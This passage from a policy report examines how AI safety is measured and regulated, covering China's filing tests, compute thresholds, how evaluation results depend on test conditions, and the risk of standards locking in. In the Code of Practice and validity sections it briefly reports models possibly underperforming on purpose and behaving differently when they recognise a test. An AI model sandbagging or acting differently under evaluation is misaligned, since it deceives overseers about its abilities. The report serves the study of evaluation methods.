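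Passing the standard's test isn't enough for a Chinese company to launch a public chatbot, which complicates the claim that a standard's measurement definition becomes the rule. But the standard still determines what the company measures, which questions it prepares and what it submits to the regulator. The officials seem to have raised the numbers without changing the kind of test.

The bank sizes, sample sizes and pass marks are the same in the 2025 standard as in the 2024 document, although models improved a great deal in between. The main change to the test of answers merged two software checks into one. Renewing the questions every month makes it harder to train a model on a fixed test, but it also means that scores of 93 percent in March and 95 percent in September may not be comparable.

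By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which rely on models already filed by others, had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Foreign companies file too. Apple has completed the filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops, according to the headline of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

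In 2024, at least, the regulator published only successful filings. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many models fail, or how often a model passes the company's test and then fails the regulator's.

### Evidence of effects on models

Chinese models refuse many more political questions than other models do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each in most cases. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller for the 30 least sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain the whole gap.

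It's much less clear that the test quotas caused this. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260 issued its document in February 2024. One of them, Baichuan, had the highest refusal rate, at 60 percent. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model tested in 2025, refused about 36 percent. Pan and Xu found one hint that the Interim Measures mattered: the version of ChatGLM tested, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was released before they took effect. But that is only one model, its academic origins might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove a causal link.

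In a more controlled comparison, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China or in a foreign or fictional country. Chinese models refused much more often when the request was about China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This looks like China's older censorship of social media, which tolerated some criticism but suppressed collective action. Again, the experiment can't separate the effect of regulation from that of training data or a company's own choices.

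In their results, the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around by rephrasing the request. A 95 percent refusal rate on plainly worded questions in the Chinese test may therefore be a poor measure of what a determined user can get out of the model.

To isolate the effect of the quotas, a researcher would need versions of the same model from before and after its filing, ideally with the regulator's comments. Companies have these versions but little reason to share them.

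### Counting training compute

The AI Act uses a number to determine whether the provider of a general-purpose model must test for the most serious risks, rather than whether the model passes a test. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

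A provider may argue that its model is an exception to the presumption. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the size of the training data, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

A FLOP count needs a system boundary, even though it sounds more objective than a bank of political questions. Under recital 111 of the Act, the count includes activities intended to improve the model before release, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that a model produces for use in training). Recitals explain a law but are not binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total and include an annex on training compute.

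A provider can work from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. Or it can work from the model itself. For the most common type of language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to learn from it. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 4 trillion tokens needs

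6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is just below the line. Now suppose that a quarter of those tokens are synthetic, and that the company generated them with an earlier model of the same size. Writing text takes only the first two operations per parameter, so a trillion tokens cost

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 10.4 × 10²⁴, or 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. The finished model is the same in both calculations.

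The guidelines also accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. If a company estimates 9.6 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.7 to 12.5 × 10²⁴, a much wider range than the synthetic data accounts for. For a model this close to the threshold, a company's choice of estimation method could matter as much as its choice of what to count.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, shows that the consultation draft suggested 10²² FLOP. The final version has 10²³, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, and the model must also be able to generate text, audio, images or video. The Commission raised this threshold tenfold within a few months, in a document that isn't binding. Changing the 10²⁵ threshold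 takes a delegated act because it is in the Act itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, higher than the EU's. The invented training run from the energy calculation, with 10,000 chips running for 90 days, would use about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40 percent of that. This is about three times the EU threshold and less than a third of the state threshold.

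The rules also differ in which compute they count. California's definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. A company close to both thresholds might have to keep two separate compute counts.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Stephen Casper and two colleagues, proposes seven principles for a counting standard that would be hard to game, work the same way across companies and countries, and not penalise safety work. Otherwise, a company that uses extra compute to make its model safer could exceed a compute threshold by doing so. Neither the EU nor California has to follow these principles.

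### Whether compute tracks risk

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Improvements in training methods support her argument, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026, and the new model would fall outside the presumption. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's count may include little of the compute used to train the large one.

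The count excludes compute used after training. A model that works on a task for hours can do things it couldn't do in a single reply, and a coding agent's task can use hundreds of times as much energy as a short chat answer. Two companies could offer the same model, one as a chatbot and the other as an agent that works for hours, and both would report the same training compute.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models worth a closer look, but not to decide which precautions a model needs. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. Compute also correlates with cost, so a threshold mostly exempts small firms and universities.

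The EU uses the number roughly as they recommend, since crossing 10²⁵ FLOP leads to an evaluation, not a ban. The criticism is strongest for models below the threshold, because unless the Commission designates a model, its provider has no duty under this part of the Act to find out whether it is dangerous.

### Testing frontier models without a standard

Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, Article 55 of the AI Act requires its provider to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No harmonised standard contains such protocols, and in October 2026 the European Parliament noted that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

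The Code of Practice fills the gap for now. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the chapter, evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, and other people should be able to reproduce them. Testers have to try seriously to bring out what the model can do, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. They should match the effort of a realistic attacker and consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. In many cases the company also needs independent outside evaluators.

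But the Code lets each company define its own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, much as providers would under the draft standards for high-risk systems. It has no equivalent of China's 1,000 questions and 90 percent, and doesn't fix a set of tasks, a number of attempts or a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Two signatories could test for help with biological weapons using different questions, give the model different tools and set different score limits for release, and both could have followed the Code. Experiments show that such differences can change a result considerably.

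Other bodies are preparing more detailed methods. In the United States, NIST has published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models (NIST AI 800-1) and, in January 2026, on automated benchmark tests of language models (NIST AI 800-2). The second is closer to a measurement definition because it covers how to choose, run and report a test. ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with projects on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and on judging the quality of chatbots' text. Britain's AI Security Institute offers Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. A shared tool like this can spread default settings that no one has voted on. China has also put metrics for models' ability to understand and generate content into a separate recommended standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration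 of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025).

| Document or rule | Legal status | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654 | Recommended, but supports a compulsory filing | Risks, question banks, samples, pass marks |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in the AI Act | Binding, as a presumption that providers can contest | Who has to evaluate for systemic risk |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | Guidance | How to count compute |
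| 10²⁶ operations in California and New York | Binding | Which developers the laws cover |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, with a basis in the AI Act | Risks to assess and the quality of tests |
| NIST AI 800-1 and 800-2 | Guidance | Recommended practices |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Voluntary | Testing methods, partly still in preparation |
| Inspect | Voluntary software | Nothing formally, though it has default settings |

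Voluntary documents can still have some legal effect. The European Commission has endorsed the Code of Practice, and the AI Act lets providers rely on an approved code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that its evaluations are adequate, and the Code is the obvious benchmark for the Commission to use.

California's SB 53 is more open-ended. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If ISO and IEC publish a method for red teaming, these developers won't have to use it, but they will have to explain publicly how their frameworks take such standards into account.

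## Experiments on how safety test results depend on test conditions

The EU's Code of Practice lets AI companies choose the tasks, tools and number of attempts for their safety evaluations. Researchers have measured how much these choices affect the results by testing the same model under different conditions.

In late 2024, national AI institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the Singaporean team first measured 89.9 percent accuracy on school arithmetic problems, while the American team measured 96.4 percent. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods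 to extract the final answer from its text. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's result rose to 96.2 percent.

On a reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team gave detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step and got a score of 82.7. The British team got 73.3 and the Singaporean team 77.5 with basic instructions. Neither benchmark measured anything dangerous, but even expert teams that met every week got results almost ten points apart.

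### The grader's instructions

Many safety tests ask a model for something harmful and have a second model, the grader, judge the answer. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the wording of the grader's instructions. Six models had each answered 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers with each version.

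Suppose a rule allowed at most 10 percent harmful answers, the same tolerance as in China's main chatbot test. The last column, calculated from Zhang's results, shows how often each model would pass:

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Passes under |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 wordings |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
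| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

Three of the six models pass or fail depending on the wording. DeepSeek V3's results vary the most, by 24.2 percentage points, but it fails every time because even its best result is over the limit.

Much of the variation came from wordings that Zhang intended to be equivalent. For example, the grader found more harm when described as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than as a "senior AI safety evaluator", though other words differed too. In this experiment, at least, the grader's wording mattered much less for the gravest dangers. It moved the harmful rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime.

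Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the results don't establish which wording is right. They show that a 10 percent limit is incomplete unless the rule also specifies the grader, but not that any regulator has adopted a wrong definition.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, changed the whole grading method. They had 13 open models answer all the questions from five safety benchmarks, then graded every answer by each benchmark's method. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any reply to its questions as unsafe, and by its method 97 percent of the answers failed. JailbreakBench counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, and by its method about 12 percent of the same answers failed.

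Changing the grading method typically moved a model's result more than changing the questions did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points respectively. But grading had the larger effect in only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings, while one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions.

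### Human graders and other languages

An international network of AI institutes compared automatic graders with human graders in two further joint exercises. The network now has ten members, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages and needed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human annotators and the automatic grader disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu, but on 5 percent or less in four of the languages. Most often, they disagreed because the automatic grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The human verdicts weren't perfect either,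 since annotators sometimes changed their minds when they reread a prompt.

The language itself had a moderate effect. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 percent for one model and 14 percent for the other. An English-only test would therefore slightly overstate these models' safety overall but understate it on privacy.

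The third exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests, run in nine languages, for fraud and leaks of private data. One of the two automatic graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23 to 41 percent. Agents are harder to grade because they can do part of a harmful task and then stop. When an agent began a fraud and then paused to ask a question, human graders marked it as a failure, but an automatic grader sometimes marked it as a pass.

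The two automatic graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter than people in Mandarin, so a regulator couldn't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

### Question format, scaffolds and tools

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to grade but unlike most real conversations. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without the answer options. Safety scores were higher without the options, by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a model graded the free-text answers, so the difference reflects both the format and the grading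 method.

In the main study, Gringras tested six models on their own and inside three *scaffolds*, meaning software that guides a model through a task or divides the work among several copies of it. The study produced 60,112 graded answers. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two points. The third, which split questions into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because it dropped the answer options.

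The averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A company that tests the bare model and then sells it inside such a scaffold could overestimate or underestimate the product's score. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software, which might have favoured that model, but the average drop remained when Gringras left Opus out.

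Some conditions matter less. In another part of the third joint exercise, British, EU and Australian testers gave two open models 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. Neither changing the agents' instructions nor removing one of their programming tools had a significant effect. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models often ran Python from the command line instead.

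To work around the missing Python tool, though, one model used 13 times as many tokens on the easier set of exercises, and the other used 120 times as many. The tool might have mattered much more under a tight token limit, so researchers can't safely study each condition separately and assume that the effects add up.

Seah and colleagues also found faults in the tests themselves. The instructions for one exercise named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In a test of dangerous abilities, such a mistake makes the model look safer than it is.

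### Computing budget per task

A token limit stops a test after the model has read and written a certain amount of text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute raised these limits far above the usual ones. The table gives the average gains that McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* for six models:

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit, tokens | Gain in points |
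|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. Still, a larger budget clearly helps with some kinds of work and hardly helps with others. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that a larger budget can also change which model looks best.

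McFadyen and colleagues also let the models resubmit answers, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Which condition makes the better test depends on the danger being tested, because a hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone following bad laboratory advice may not notice the mistake for weeks.

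In the institute's own hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, but in the joint exercise of July 2025, the two open models gained almost nothing beyond one million. Both the exercises and the models were different, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually achieve more with large token budgets. If a regulator had set a limit of one million tokens based on the 2025 evidence, the test would have become more lenient with each new generation of models, even though its wording stayed the same.

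### How many attempts count as "can"

Safety rules often ask whether a model *can* do something dangerous. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If tries are independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent chance in fifty. A rule against releasing a model that "can" break into a company's network therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the number of tries. If "can" means a better than even chance of at least one success, this model passes with ten tries and fails with fifty.

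Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose a model solves 5 percent of 100 hacking exercises on the first try. If it has a 5 percent chance of solving each exercise on every try, fifty tries at each will solve about 92 of them. But if it can only ever solve the same five, fifty tries will still solve five. Real models seem to fall between these cases. On one set of 79 hacking exercises in the joint test, each model made ten attempts per exercise, and results were mixed across attempts on 45 exercises for one model and 39 for the other.

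A safeguard should be judged by whether the model gets it right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency, but for basic ability rather than danger. In one of its 544 questions, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers sampled six answers to each question.

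The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of answers right on a single try. On the same questions, they averaged 86 percent when a model had to get all 16 answers right for a group of four questions, with four answers to each. They scored 100 percent when one right answer in 16 was enough.

These results also show that a model's chance of getting a series of answers all right depends on whether its mistakes are independent. A model that was right 98 percent of the time and made independent mistakes would get 16 answers in a row right only 72 percent of the time. The real models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general.

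Refusals of harmful requests vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each request only once misclassifies 7.6 percent of them, because a model may refuse on one try and comply on the next. More tests help, but a company can't test as many requests as its users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly solves this by using the riskiest of 1,000 test questions to forecast how risky the worst of 100,000 would be. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test questions.

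### What counts as success

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people instead of models. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. A random half could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Whether the AI helped depends on the outcome measure:

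| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

By the first measure, AI didn't help. The second result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and the third meets it. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them.

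The first measure deserves the most weight because the researchers chose it in advance, which prevented them from picking a favourable one later. But only nine people completed all three tasks, four of them with AI. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result is weak evidence that AI was harmless. The pass mark also depended on the researchers' judgement. After the trial, but before they knew who had used AI, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because the materials they had provided made that target unrealistic.

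Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both trials used several of the same models, so a regulator would have found a large danger by measuring written answers but none by measuring finished laboratory work. The people and tasks also differed, so the outcome measure may not explain the whole difference. The models date from mid-2025, and neither trial shows how much current ones would help.

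### Whether a score measures the danger it is named after

A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call a test *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half of the papers discussed validity, and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), citing the same review, reports that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

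The best recent review of safety tests, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), covers about 210 benchmarks. Only 38 percent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. In 68 percent, the model gave a single reply to an isolated request, although many real dangers involve long conversations or agents. The review describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem. For example, a test's author might represent the danger of cyberattacks by a list of requests, and then represent the model's replies by one number. Each step can leave out important parts of the danger. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a few agents in the third joint exercise treated their task as a simulation.

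The most reliable way to check a test is to compare its scores with what happens in use, as researchers did for refrigerators and cars. This is hard for the most serious AI dangers because it would mean waiting for attacks to happen. Laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can partly substitute for this comparison, but they take months, and AI companies release new models in the meantime.

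It takes less work to check whether different tests of the same danger agree. Two benchmarks that both measure fraud should rank models more similarly than one benchmark's fraud and hate speech questions do. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this check to ten kinds of harm, and four passed. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. This part of their study was exploratory, but it suggests that a regulator could swap one fraud benchmark for another without changing the rankings much, while the choice of privacy benchmark could decide which models look safe.

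## When a measure becomes hard to replace, and whether safety evaluations are at that point

A badly chosen privacy benchmark does limited damage if the regulator can replace it a year later. Economists have studied why people sometimes fail to replace a poor method, but they have mostly looked at technologies rather than official tests.

### Typewriters and test methods

The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to attempts to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and newer designs soon made the layout unnecessary, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on it.

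David gives three reasons why QWERTY became hard to replace. A typewriter was useful only to an employer who could find typists trained on its layout. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive, which gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could rearrange the keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

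Product tests can become hard to replace in the same way. Engineers design products around a test, its results become easier to compare as more users adopt it, and a laboratory has few other uses for an eight-metre fire rig.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this idea into a model, which also works for test methods. Suppose firms arrive in random order and each must choose method A or method B for good. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a method adds 1 to its value. A firm that naturally prefers B therefore compares

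value of A = 8 + number of firms already using A

value of B = 10 + number of firms already using B

It chooses A once A leads by more than 2:

| A's lead in users | Advantage of A for firms that prefer A | Advantage of A for firms that prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 | 52 | 48 |

Once A leads by 3, every firm chooses it, and each choice increases the lead. On average, one of the methods gets that far ahead after only nine firms. Both start with an equal chance of winning, but whichever the first firm happens to choose then has a two in three chance.

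The last column also shows the subsidy a regulator would have to pay to persuade the next firm that prefers B to use it. The subsidy would need to be slightly above 1 at a lead of 3 and more than 48 at a lead of 50.

The worse method can win. Suppose each adopter adds 2 to the value of B, perhaps because laboratories learn more from using it, but adds 1 to the value of A. If the first three firms all prefer A, which happens one time in eight, A wins anyway. After 100 firms have adopted A, the next firm that prefers B gets a value of 108 from A. It would have got 210 from B if those 100 firms had chosen B instead.

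The model assumes that every new user adds to a method's value. Arthur points out that two technologies can share the market if this benefit levels off. In the first example, if other users could never add more than 2 to a method's value, each firm would stick with its own favourite. The model also assumes that firms don't look ahead. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely. Firms that expect a law to cite method A may adopt it before it has any lead.

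Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied how users who already share a standard move to a better one. Suppose ten companies use the same test. Each would gain 5 if all ten switched to a new one, but a company that switched alone would lose 3, because nobody could compare its results with the others'. In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 paper, the companies all switch if each knows that the others want to, since the first can count on the rest to follow. If they are unsure what the others want, all ten may wait. Their 1986 paper adds the *installed base*, the existing users who can't easily move, so the first newcomers to adopt a better method bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible.

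Governments can solve this problem by ordering everyone to switch on the same day, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right. Whether an official test is replaced should therefore depend less on uncertainty about what others will do than on whether the people who can order the change want to.

### How common is lock-in to a bad standard?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis rejected the keyboard example. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between layouts, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard, which David had treated as superior. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the claim that the past influences the future, which hardly anyone disputes, from the much stronger claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them.

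Evidence for the stronger claim is scarce. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), in 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether participants in experimental markets would stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did.

To prove lock-in, a critic has to show that a better test was available and worth the cost of changing, not just that the current test is old. The American refrigerator test is old and artificial, but its results came close to actual energy use, so replacing it might have wasted money.

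The objection is weaker for tests that a law requires. The maker of a better keyboard can lend out machines or pay for typing lessons, and recover the money from later sales. A company with a better emissions test can't win customers this way while authorities accept only the official result. The assumption about how often people charge plug-in hybrids is a better example of lock-in than QWERTY, because regulators know it is still wrong and could easily correct it. But researchers tend to write histories of tests that went wrong, so a few such cases can't show how common the problem is.

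### When companies work for the test

A test can also lose its value because people respond to it. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of this, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The more the employer pays for measured results, the less effort the employee puts into the other tasks, so a weaker reward can lead to better work overall.

Suppose an AI company has 100 working days to spend on safety. The official test covers plainly worded harmful requests but not long conversations in which a user gradually leads the model astray. If the protection from each kind of work equals the square root of the days spent on it, an even split gives

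√50 + √50 ≈ 14.1

Spending all 100 days on the tested requests raises protection against them from 7.1 to √100 = 10, but lowers total protection by 29 percent.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation in the 1970s about social statistics, such as school test scores. People have more reason to manipulate a number when it counts more in decisions.

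This distortion is different from lock-in because it can begin on a test's first day, even if the regulator could replace the test within a week. A locked-in test can also be outdated without anyone gaming it. Europe's old fuel test probably had both problems, since carmakers learned to exploit it and it stayed in force for years while its results got worse.

### Are the conditions for lock-in present?

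Economic theory and the histories of older tests suggest that a measurement definition becomes hard to replace under five conditions: laws cite it, organizations have sunk money into facilities and certificates, results must be comparable over time, revision is slow, and the method's owners profit from it. AI safety evaluations only partly meet these conditions.

A measure is hardest to replace when a law cites it, because a company can't then switch to a better test on its own. The AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't name a specific test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks), but companies still choose the tests behind them. China is the exception, with fixed question banks and pass marks.

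Training compute is closer to lock-in than any safety test, because the EU and both states already use it to decide which developers have extra duties. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for US regulation that would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same number as in the AI Act, if the developers also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less compute over time, and that a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense. By then, several laws could depend on training compute.

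Little money is tied up in particular safety tests so far. Most are software, and an evaluator with access to a model can run a new benchmark on the same computers. Laboratory trials are more expensive, but their equipment has other uses. That amount could grow quickly if governments began licensing evaluators, since a firm that had trained its staff and designed its procedures around a licensed method would have a reason to oppose replacing it.

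The need for comparable results gives regulators some reason to keep old tests. Anthropic's framework would require a risk report every six months, including material changes in what the company's models can do, and a new test could make such changes hard to see. But AI evaluators can link old and new results by running the new test on last year's model, if the company has kept it. Fire laboratories lack this option because they destroy the wall they test.

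Slow revision is not yet a problem for tests of ability, because models outgrow them so fast. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, appeared in November 2023, when the best method using OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 39 percent correctly. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored above 70 percent on the hardest part, better than the experts OpenAI had recruited. Researchers call a test *saturated* once nearly every model scores close to 100 percent, at which point the scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

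Whether a saturated test gets replaced depends on whom the saturation hurts. If a high score means that a model is dangerous, as on a hacking test, saturation makes every new model look dangerous, and companies will demand a harder test. Companies have no reason to complain about a saturated test on which a high score means that a model is safe, because every model passes. Such a test could stay in force for years, and China's unchanged pass marks may be an early example.

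The last condition, that owners profit from the measure, is only partly met. Many benchmarks are public, but evaluation firms sell their expertise, and a company gains if a regulator adopts the method it already uses. Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding evaluator. An evaluator with a lenient method would then have a commercial reason to keep it.

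By these conditions, safety evaluations are not yet hard to replace. That could change quickly, because a law that named a specific test and licensed firms to run it would create several of the conditions at once.

### Standardise now or wait?

The best argument for an early standard is that it makes a law easier to enforce. If a law requires a safety evaluation but doesn't define one, a company can pick conditions that suit it. Even the wording of the grader's instructions can decide whether a model passes, as Zhang's experiment showed, and a regulator could hardly prove that the company had chosen the wrong wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in discussing one US proposal with undefined terms, that a rule is enforceable only once its terms are defined.

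Waiting also lets the default settings of popular testing tools spread, and in Arthur's model a lead of 3 adopters is much easier to reverse than a lead of 50.

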